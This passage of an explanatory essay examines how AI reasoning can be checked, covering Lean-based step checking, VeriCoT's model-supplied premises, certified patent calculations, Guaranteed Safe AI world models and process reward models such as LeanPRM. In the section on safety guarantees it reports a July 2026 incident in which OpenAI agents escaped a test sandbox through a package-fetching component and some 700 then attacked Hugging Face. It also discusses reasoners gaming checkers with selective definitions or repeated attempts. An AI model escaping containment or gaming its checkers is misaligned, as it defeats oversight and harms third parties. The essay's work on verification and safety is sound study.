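Speed matters more for a chain of thought than for a theorem. Safe can check all the steps of a finished solution at the same time, but HERMES makes the reasoner wait, allowing up to 60 seconds for a Lean run and 15 minutes for a whole problem. Axiom's prover has in some cases taken about 24 hours to solve and formalize an open research problem, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), which is very fast for research but too slow for someone waiting for a chatbot to reply.

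Finally, even if translation were instant, a checker would still have to work out which sentences are claims, which assumptions are still in force, and whether a false claim affects the conclusion. Unlike a finished proof, a chain of thought mixes claims with plans, guesses and abandoned attempts. For example, "Let's try k = 2" is neither true nor false, and "The total is 140 kN" may hold only under an assumption that the model made a page earlier and has since dropped.

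In the Fermat project, for example, the formal proof is about as well checked as a proof can be, but the chain of thought that led to it remains unchecked. On the third day, Claude was planning a proof based on a general claim about the coefficients of certain functions. Another agent pointed out that the claim was wrong, and Claude dropped that approach. A step checker would have been right to flag the claim, but the error did not affect the final theorem. Anthropic published this and other excerpts from Claude's reasoning with a note that it had not independently verified the mathematics in them.

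### Is routine checking practical?

Finished mathematics can increasingly be formalized automatically. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers, provided they know what the theorem should say. Specialists worry more about the quality of AI formalizations than about whether AI can produce them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call AI remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that formalizing everything in haste could do lasting damage.

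For software, the xv6 and library projects show that a specialist team can now verify real programs in months. The team still needs people who can write a meaningful specification, and 240 lines of proof per line of code is a lot to maintain if the program keeps changing.

Checking each step of a live chain of thought is less advanced. The published results for Safe and HERMES come from models that are now old, and newer ones would surely leave fewer true steps unproved. The LeanSide study of student proofs already suggests this, since only about 4% of correct, faithfully translated steps were rejected. But better provers don't solve the problems of translating steps and deciding which sentences in a chain count as steps. For now, step checking works well as an aid to the reasoner but poorly as a condition for accepting its answer.

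In mathematics and code, it is usually better to let the model explore freely and then require a formal proof of its conclusion. The proof doesn't show whether the original reasoning was sound, but the reader can rely on the result without knowing that.

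## Premises and the limits of logic outside mathematics

A Lean proof starts from a few axioms that mathematicians have studied for decades, while an argument about a crane, a tax bill or a drug starts from documents, measurements and whatever the writer takes for granted. The third premise of the argument for a small checker holds only if the reader can accept these starting points and they leave out nothing that would overturn the conclusion.

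Everyday arguments also leave many premises unstated. Someone who works out a person's age from a birth year wouldn't usually write down that an age cannot exceed the number of years since birth. A formal checker rejects the step without that premise, so somebody has to supply it.

### Letting a model supply the premises

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, give this job to a language model. Their system takes a question, a source document and a chain of thought, and handles each step as follows:

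1. A model translates the step into first-order logic, a formal language for stating properties of objects, relations between them, and claims about all or some of them. If the vocabulary is too small, the model extends it and tries again, up to three times. If that fails too, the step counts as untranslatable.
2. The solver Z3 looks for a situation in which the step and all the statements accepted so far are true together. If there is none, the step is a contradiction.
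3. Z3 then looks for a situation in which the accepted statements are true and the step is false. If there is none, the step follows from them and passes.
4. If the step neither follows nor contradicts anything, a model proposes extra premises, taken from the source or from common sense. The system discards any that contradict the accepted statements. If the step follows with the help of the others, it passes. Otherwise it counts as ungrounded.
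5. Optionally, a model acting as judge decides whether the premises are acceptable.

A chain is valid only if every step passes. In one example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023:

| Step in the chain of thought | Premise that the model supplies | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie, born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
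| In 2023 Charlie is at most 18 | A person's age is at most the year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| Anyone of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | Anyone under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The source document |
| Charlie qualifies | None needed | |

Feng and colleagues write that the system would have reported an inconsistency if the second step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", but by their own rules it should not. The supplied premise only sets an upper limit of 2023 − 2005 = 18, and a ten-year-old Charlie would satisfy both that limit and the claim. The claim is therefore unsupported but not contradicted. To contradict it, the system would also need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. The distinction matters because a contradiction counts against the chain immediately,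 whereas an unsupported step prompts the model to look for a premise that would support it.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three sets of questions. ProofWriter contains small artificial puzzles that state facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions about research abstracts, and the third set contains questions about American tax law. Feng and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of passing chains with a correct final answer, which differs from the precision of an error detector. The figures below for failing chains are derived from the published ones.

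| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among passing chains | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers among failing chains | 61% | 80% | 79% |
| Chains that pass without generated premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

A pass is good evidence that the answer is right on the puzzles, but very weak evidence on the biomedical questions, where chains that failed were right almost as often as those that passed.

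Almost everything that the system accepts depends on premises from a model. Without them, about two of 367 chains on tax law pass, down from about 56. The judge, also a language model, found that 87.3% to 96.4% of the premises attributed to a source had support there. It accepted 93.0% of the common-sense premises on BioASQ, 90.5% on ProofWriter and 83.9% on tax law. At the tax-law rate, if premises are independent, the chance that three common-sense premises are all acceptable is about 59%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot guarantee that its premises are correct.

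### How a generated premise can rescue a bad argument

Adding the right premise can make any step follow. The simplest such premise is the step itself, as in the first row of Charlie's example. Another is "if everything accepted so far is true, then this step is true". A generator that can choose its own premises can therefore make any argument valid, unless the argument contradicts something already accepted. Whether the repaired argument deserves belief depends entirely on the added premises.

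In the lift example, one of the four cables has a kink and the correct total is 140 kN. If the chain of thought asserts that the kink rule does not cover these cables before the system has recorded that rule, the assertion contradicts nothing, so the model looks for a premise to support it. It might offer "small kinks do not weaken certified steel cables" as common sense. The exemption and a total of 160 kN would then follow. Only the judge could then reject the false premise, and it does not require common-sense premises to have support in the source. An invented premise therefore faces a weaker test when the generator labels it common sense than when it attributes it to the document.

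The omission is easier to miss. The chain of thought mentions four cables rated at 40 kN each and concludes that their total capacity is 160 kN. The model finds the number of cables and their rating in the source, then adds the premise that the capacity of several cables is the sum of their ratings. A judge who examines these premises one at a time may accept them all because each looks reasonable. The system looks for facts that support a step, so it may never pass the solver the fact that one cable is kinked.

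One published example has the same gap. A puzzle about animals states that the mouse eats the tiger and the rabbit eats the dog. The chain of thought claims that the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of one animal eating another. The source contradicts this claim, but VeriCoT rejects the step as ungrounded. The fact about the rabbit was not among the premises because no step had needed it.

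The system's feedback can also lead the reasoner to drop a caveat. In one of the tax questions, a step mentioned that there might be "jurisdictional implications". The system could not translate a possibility and reported an error, so the reasoner removed the step and the chain passed. Feng and colleagues consider the step unnecessary, and perhaps it was, but "the kink might reduce the capacity" would cause the same error and could be removed in the same way. Across the three sets, one round of such feedback raised the pass rate by 8 to 15 points but changed the accuracy of the answers by less than two points in either direction.

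As with the definitions fixed in advance, both manipulations would fail if someone entered all the relevant facts and rules before checking began. A total of 160 kN would then contradict them, and adding a premise could not remove the contradiction. But for a long contract or a collection of medical papers, someone first has to decide what is relevant, which is a large part of what the reader wanted the reasoner to do.

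Later systems make the added premises easier to see. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks steps while the model is still reasoning, and requires the reasoner to split each step into the statements it draws on, the implicit assumptions and background it adds, and the new conclusion. A solver checks the logic, and a judge assesses whether the added assumptions have a basis. *NSF-CoT* also combines a solver with a model judge, and scores whether the context supports a step separately from whether the step is valid. A reader can then find an invented exemption in a list of assumptions instead of in the middle of a paragraph, but a missing kink still won't appear in the list.

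### Certified calculations about a patent

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) explicitly separates the judgments a model makes from the calculations Lean checks. A patent claim lists the elements of an invention, and a product infringes it only if every element is present. A language-processing component splits the claim into elements, compares each one with the product's documentation, and scores the match from 0 to 1. Lean then checks the calculations based on these scores.

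Some elements depend on others. If an element's dependencies all reach a threshold of 0.65, the element keeps its own score, and otherwise it gets zero. The coverage of the claim is the weighted average of the results. One example has three elements:

| Element | Weight | Match score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printed circuit board | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Memory devices mounted on the board | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
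| Memory organised into a first number of "ranks" | 2.0 | 0.82 | 1.64 |

The coverage is 2.78 / 3.3, or about 84%. Under a different interpretation of the claim's terms, the score for the third element falls to 0.58. If the other scores stay the same, coverage drops to about 70%. In the full example of 15 elements, three other elements depend on this one, and their scores fall to zero because 0.58 is below the threshold. Lean can certify the calculation under either interpretation, but a court can't use it to determine which interpretation is right. The percentage also doesn't establish whether there is infringement, since a single missing element can decide the case.

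Koomullil accurately compares the system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures entered. The proofs require only that each match score lies between 0 and 1, so a component that picked scores at random would receive equally valid certificates. Lean has verified the certificate-generating code only for the coverage calculation. The correctness arguments for several other analyses, including the one for products that are equivalent to a patented invention without matching its wording, are still informal sketches. The main example is synthetic and has no court decision to compare it with.

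The separation is still useful because a lawyer who disagrees with the result can examine the scores and the interpretation without redoing the calculation.

### Where a valid argument leaves the question open

The lift and the patent both mix calculation with judgments of other kinds. The following table takes six kinds of claim that come up outside mathematics, with examples from the work of a crane:

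| Kind of claim | Example | What a formal checker can verify | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | The fourth cable has a kink | What follows from the inspection record | The inspection and the record |
| Probabilistic | Both brakes fail together once in a million lifts | The calculation | The failure rates, and that the failures are independent |
| Rule with exceptions | A cable of this type counts at 40 kN | What follows if no listed exception applies | That the list is complete and that none applies |
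| Vague | The crane must stop in "strong wind" | The result under each proposed definition | The choice of definitions |
| Evaluative | A safety factor of 1.25 is enough | What follows from that factor | The choice of factor |
| Universal | The hook never rises above 30 metres | A proof that covers every sequence of commands in a model | That the model matches the crane |

Kang and Kim explain why empirical claims can't have the kind of verifier that proofs have. Definitions and axioms determine whether a file contains a valid proof, but whether a cable has a kink depends on the physical cable. A program can check that a conclusion follows from recorded data, but this doesn't establish that the data are accurate.

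A solver can still detect conflicts between empirical claims, as VeriCoT did in a chain about delivering drugs through channels in cell membranes. The chain gave the channels a size limit of 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and then concluded that large therapeutic molecules could pass through them. The model supplied the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 showed that the statements could not all be true. Deciding which one was false, or whether the translation had made the size limit too strict, would require knowledge of biology.

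Probability calculations often rely on assumptions that the data do not establish. Suppose a crane has two brakes, either of which can hold the load, and each fails once in 1,000 lifts. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail together once in a million lifts (1,000 × 1,000). Without independence, a checker can prove only that they fail together at most once in 1,000 lifts. The actual rate could be that high if, for example, the same contaminated oil disables both. Adding independence as an axiom would let the checker prove the one-in-a-million figure, but it would not make the brakes any safer. Kang and Kim raise the same objection to learning systems that assume independent data from a single fixed distribution in order to prove that their estimates will approach the true probability.

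Uncertainty in the premises also accumulates. If a valid argument uses ten premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability of the conclusion could be as low as 50%, because the ten 5% chances of error could add up. If the premises are independent, the minimum rises to about 60%. A reader who finds every premise convincing can still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

In first-order logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, but people withdraw conclusions drawn from rules with exceptions when they learn that an exception applies. For example, "Cables of this type can carry 40 kN" is a reasonable rule until somebody notices a kink in the cable. A translator can write the exceptions into the rule, but the checker then needs a premise that none of them applies. People often infer this premise from silence, assuming that a cable has no kink because the inspection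 report doesn't mention one. That works only if the inspector would have recorded every kink. Some logic puzzles stipulate that anything that doesn't follow from the stated facts is false, but documents about the real world rarely come with such a guarantee.

Patent law has a more complex example. An applicant who narrows a claim during examination is presumed to have given up whatever the old wording covered and the new wording doesn't. The patent holder can rebut this presumption on three grounds, one of which is that nobody could have foreseen the equivalent technology at the time. Koomullil formalizes the rule, but the user has to enter "true" or "false" for each ground. Lean can combine the three answers correctly, but the parties will probably dispute the answers themselves.

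A checker can at least test whether a vague term affects the conclusion. Suppose a crane must stop in a "strong wind", and reasonable definitions of that term range from 10 to 14 metres per second. At 16 metres per second, the crane must stop under all of them. At 12, the answer depends on the definition, and the checker can report that it does. Whoever proposes the definitions still has to include all the reasonable ones, and a manipulative reasoner would include only those that support its conclusion.

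Whether the lift is allowed also depends on a value judgment, the choice of safety factor. The required capacity is 1.25 times the load, or 150 kN. If the factor were 1.15, the requirement would be 138 kN, and the damaged set of cables, at 140 kN, would pass. Tests of steel can show how often cables break at each margin, but they can't determine how much risk to the people below is acceptable in exchange for moving more loads. A checker can work out what each factor permits and detect when two demands conflict, but it can't choose between them.

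### Claims that something will never fail

A safety guarantee is often a claim about all possible cases. One failure refutes it, but ordinary tests cannot establish it, just as they cannot establish that a kernel is sound. Kang and Kim contrast this with the claim that a theorem has a proof, which a single proof establishes. They illustrate the difference with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. The agents combined previously unknown weaknesses to get out through the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

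A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried, usually by means of an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start and survives every step. Suppose that a crane's controller obeys a command only if the hook will end up, and stay throughout the movement, at 30 metres or below. The proof has three parts:

1. The hook starts on the ground, which is below 30 metres.
2. If the hook is at 30 metres or below, any command that the controller obeys keeps it there.
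3. A hook at 30 metres or below is not above 30 metres.

Together these cover every sequence of commands, including any that an attacker designs. The proof doesn't need to list the sequences because it is about a single arbitrary step. In principle, a program could instead check every state of a real controller, since a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, but any ordinary computer has far too many states to check.

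The proof is about a hook in a mathematical model. It applies to the actual crane only if the height sensor is accurate, the motor does what the controller tells it, and nothing else can move the hook. Kang and Kim use "schema" for the rules that connect the symbols in a model to things in the world. In the July incident, the agents escaped through a component that the tests treated as a channel for fetching software packages, although someone could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim argue that a safety proof based on that description would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

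Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because theorems aren't deployed as working systems. Attackers can also exploit it, since anyone who finds an unmodelled route out of a system doesn't need to get a false proof past the checker.

### Certifying AI systems against a model of the world

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind to powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit. The AI may remain impossible to understand, since the guarantee concerns its behaviour or outputs and doesn't depend on how it arrived at them. This approach also uses a trusted checker to check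 an untrusted reasoner, but it requires trusting the world model too.

They first argue that testers can miss serious failures and that a system may behave differently after deployment. They then compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but not necessarily proof, since bridge engineers also rely on approximate models and generous safety margins.

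The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data and the software |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that scientists have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
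| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Engineers already write models by hand for parts of aircraft and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to help build models of economies, ecosystems or human users. They suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. They also recognise that physics alone would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that someone has to learn from data.

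#### The objection that no proof can validate the model

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. One of his examples is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. This check could not guarantee a safe landing, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

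Dickson thinks harder cases are far out of reach. He says that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which Dickson regards as close to the limit at the time. A model would also need accurate data about its starting conditions, which are often the most expensive part to obtain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is close enough to reality.

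A comment published with Dickson's essay argues that he attacks a stronger claim than the researchers made. They had suggested, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating a human body. The correction is fair, but the narrower proof covers only the pathogens that someone has specified, and the specification may not include all the dangerous ones.

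Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main point is that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if it allows for everything that could really happen. In the lift example, suppose nobody knows how much the kinked cable can carry, and the model gives only a range of 0 to 20 kN. With the three sound cables, the total capacity is between 120 and 140 kN.

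| Load | Required capacity | What the cautious model proves |
|---|---|---|
| 90 kN | 112.5 kN | Permitted, since even 120 kN is enough |
| 100 kN | 125 kN | Nothing, because the answer depends on the kinked cable |
| 120 kN | 150 kN | Not permitted, since even 140 kN is too little |

Two of the three loads have a definite answer despite the missing information, so requiring complete data is too strict. The middle row has no definite answer because a model proves less as it allows for more possibilities. One that allowed for every possible human reaction to a chatbot's advice might prove almost nothing. The model also has to include the actual situation. If a second cable has a kink that nobody noticed, which no proof within the model can rule out, the real total may be below 120 kN, and the guarantee for the lightest load fails.

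The original proposal includes such errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guarantee is about 99% over ten steps but only about 37% over a thousand. The guarantee is therefore weak over many steps unless the error rate is tiny, and that rate has to be estimated from evidence about the world.

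Ammann's reply also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler, safer controller when they diverge. This would help when a power grid drifts slowly out of its expected range, but it would help less when a cable snaps or when someone has already followed advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such an AI needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. People might also be unable to read the AI's model. The paper argues more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a formal model at least requires people to write them down where others can challenge them.

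#### Later work on world models

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive world model together with a simplified symbolic version that a program can analyse, measure the error that the simplification introduces, and correct deviations as they appear. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

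The largest practical attempt has changed direction. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple originally led and Ammann now directs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled a planned call for projects that would have given quantitative safety guarantees for AI in physical systems, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It also redirected £18 million from training specialised AI models to general tools for modelling and verification. ARIA attributes the changes to the rapid progress of AI and does not say that world models proved unworkable. In cybersecurity, however, the gap between a model and the world is comparatively small, because much of what needs modelling is software. In a later round, ARIA gave £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove widely used software and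 hardware secure.

In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving. The programme is therefore developing ways for people to check these for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and for groups with different interests to agree on acceptable risks. For scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A checker could then show that the parts of a climate model are consistent with one another, but scientists would still need observations to test whether the model describes the climate accurately.

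## Small trained models as step checkers

A kernel can check only statements written in a formal language, which leaves out much of ordinary reasoning. A model trained to judge steps works directly on the prose the user reads. If its input includes the source document, it could in principle detect that an argument about the lift never mentions the kink. Most of the trained checkers discussed here have between half a billion and eight billion parameters, so running them takes little compute.

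### From step scores to a verdict

The standard design is the process reward model. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it as a function that takes a question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns the probability that the next step is correct:

```
p_t = PRM(question, steps 1 to t−1, step t)
```

An outcome reward model reads the whole solution and returns a single probability that the final answer is correct.

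To accept or reject a whole chain, or to choose between several, a user has to combine the step scores. Three common ways are to multiply them, to take the lowest, or to take the last:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten scores of 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct. The product ranks the short chain in the first row above the longer one in the second, while the minimum ranks the longer one higher. The last score does not reflect the weak step in the third row.

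The product also favours omissions, because deleting a step removes a factor below 1. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) had seven scoring models each choose among 32 solutions to a problem, then replaced one candidate with a copy of a solution with one step removed. The choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean, which corrects for length, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The difference was only one or two points for a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Counting right answers can miss such changes. On one set of 500 problems, the two rules picked different solutions 121 times but got the same number of answers right.

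### Labels from people and from sampled continuations

Training a process reward model requires labels showing which steps are correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first error. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions were incorrect ones that the latest version of the checker at the time had rated highly, since those expose its mistakes.

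For each of 500 test problems, the finished checker picked one of 1,860 solutions, and its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time. Ranking solutions by the minimum of their step scores instead of the product gave 77.6%. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the checker's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

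The checker could still miss a plausible error. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up as they started. The checker accepted a step that counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, out of 30 possible outcomes. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten ways, and the answer is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

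Human labels are expensive, and labelers relied on written instructions and their own judgement to decide whether a step was correct. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step. A kernel's rules, by contrast, define exactly which steps it accepts.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labellers with automatic labelling. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the known answer. This costs less than human labelling, but it measures the chance of eventual success rather than whether the step is correct. If a chain states that 3 × 40 + 20 = 160 and half the completions correct the error and reach the right answer, the false step gets a label of 0.5. A correct step in a very hard problem may get 0 because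 no completion reaches the answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested each version in two ways. One test counted how often the checker chose a solution with the right answer from eight candidates. The other, ProcessBench, requires a checker to name the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a checker can't do well by accepting everything.

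| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking reverses between the two tests, although the differences in correct answers are small. The training solutions also differ, so the comparison with PRM800K doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, a checker can evidently be good at choosing answers but poor at finding errors. In four public checkers that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these process reward models worked largely as outcome reward models.

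The difference is clearest when a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step. Nearly all the public checkers found the error in fewer than half of these cases, and one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found it in 3.8%. Zhang and colleagues did better by training only on solutions where sampled continuations and a judge model agreed on the first error. Their largest checker, with 72 billion parameters, found the error in 58.1% of cases.

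The source of the labels also determines how to combine the step scores. When each score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same risk repeatedly. With labels from people or a judge, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score.

### LeanPRM: labels from a proof assistant

A proof assistant can supply step labels too. When a model already writes its proofs in Lean, Lean's report of which step failed can serve directly as a training reward, as in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026). *LeanPRM*, released in October 2026, instead uses Lean to train a checker that reads only prose. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues produced the labels as follows:

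1. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof in a single pass. Each step has two parts, a sentence of ordinary mathematics and the line of Lean that carries it out.
2. Lean checks the lines in order. The model does not see the results, because it would then repair its mistakes, and the training needs genuine ones.
3. If a line fails, a second call to a model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is at fault. It may try once to repair the syntax. It also discards proofs whose sentences and Lean lines describe different mathematics.
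4. Steps before the first remaining failure count as correct. The failing step and everything after it count as incorrect.

This procedure and some later filtering produced 10,634 proofs from about 17,800 theorems. The proofs contain 152,005 labelled steps, and none of the labelling was done by people. Of the proofs, 6,370 are correct and 4,264 are faulty.

Writing the sentence and the Lean line together avoids translating finished prose. But a model writes both, and another model call decides whether they match, so the labels still depend on a model's judgement of meaning.

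A failed Lean line is also weak evidence of a mathematical error. In one proof, the model correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it cited the library's version in a form that Lean did not accept. To find out how common this was, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 30 failed steps from each of four classes of formal failure, without showing it the labels:

| Kind of failure | Steps judged sound |
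|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Automation that could not finish the goal | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Other | 26 of 30 (87%) |

They therefore removed all proofs whose first failure was in one of these classes, about a third of the faulty proofs. Some noise remained. The judge labeled 13 of 30 invalid bounds as sound, in addition to the 13 of 30 unjustified assumptions mentioned earlier.

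The "correct" labels seem much more reliable. In another audit, before the removal, the judge disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. This is to be expected from a kernel, which guarantees only the proofs it accepts. But nobody screened the original Lean lines for gaps marked `sorry`, and one training proof labelled correct contains such a gap.

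#### The training reward

The checker is a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. It reads a theorem and the numbered sentences, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Let R_c be the share of truly correct steps that it labels correct, and R_i the share of truly incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof with an error, the reward is:

```
reward = 0.7 × (R_c × R_i) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)
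```

For a proof without errors, the term in the first brackets is 1 if the checker labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise. A verdict that contradicts the step labels scores 0.

For example, a four-step argument about the lift might correctly give the 150 kN threshold and the cable ratings in its first two steps, claim in the third that 3 × 40 + 20 = 160, and conclude in the fourth that the lift is permitted. Under LeanPRM's rules, the last two steps are incorrect.

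| Steps the checker flags | R_c | R_i | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | Right | 1.00 |
| 4 only | 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.65 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 1 | Right | 0.65 |
| All four | 0 | 1 | Right | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | Wrong | 0 |

Multiplying the two shares gives the checker little reward for flagging everything and none for accepting everything. Averaging them would have given it half the step reward in either case.

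#### How well it works

The next table compares the checker with the same model before training, a version trained the same way on PRM800K, and the commercial models from the earlier comparison (GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of Claude). LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs held back from training, scored by the percentage of proofs in which every label is right. PRMBench measures how often a checker finds the first error. The score for IMO-GradingBench, the set of olympiad solutions with human marks described earlier, is balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50.

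| Checker | LeanPRM-Bench | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 48.2 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Four commercial models | 71.7–80.3 | 79.8–84.9 | 47.1–48.6 | 80.7–85.4 |

The small checker's 74.7% on LeanPRM-Bench is level with the scores of much larger models, but the same pipeline produced the test and the training data, using the same Claude models to write proofs and the same labelling rules. IMO-GradingBench is a better guide to unfamiliar proofs, and the checker scores 14 to 19 points below the commercial models there. It still beat training on PRM800K by 9.4 points on that test, and by about as much on a fifth test, Hard2Verify.

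LeanPRM training barely improved performance on ProcessBench, and the version trained on PRM800K scored eight points higher. The PRM800K training data resemble the short solutions in ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that a difference in labeling conventions contributed. LeanPRM counts a true but unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the missing justification makes the solution invalid.

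The checker was of little practical benefit in picking one of 16 olympiad solutions. It picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The version trained on PRM800K did so 33.2% of the time. It accepted about 79% of all the solutions although only 30% were correct, so it must have accepted at least 70% of the faulty ones.

### Error rates without a soundness theorem

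LeanPRM's labels come from Lean, but the trained checker can still accept steps that Lean rejects. One proof in the test set relies on a false algebraic identity. Lean rejected that step and all four commercial models flagged it, but a version of the checker trained for longer accepted the whole proof.

The soundness argument for the toy kernel takes three short cases because the kernel has three rules. A trained checker has billions of numbers adjusted to fit examples, and nobody knows how to prove that everything it accepts is correct. We can instead measure its error rate on a sample of arguments, but the rate may be quite different for others, especially ones written to get past the checker.

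Even a low error rate gives poor protection against repeated attempts. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad arguments, and a reasoner submits 200 independent attempts to show that the lift is permitted. The chance that at least one gets through is:

```
1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87
```

To keep this chance below 1%, the checker could wrongly accept only about one bad argument in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on roughly 60,000 bad arguments and finding no wrong acceptances. LeanPRM-Bench has only 100 faulty proofs, so a checker that rejected all of them could still wrongly accept 3% of bad arguments.

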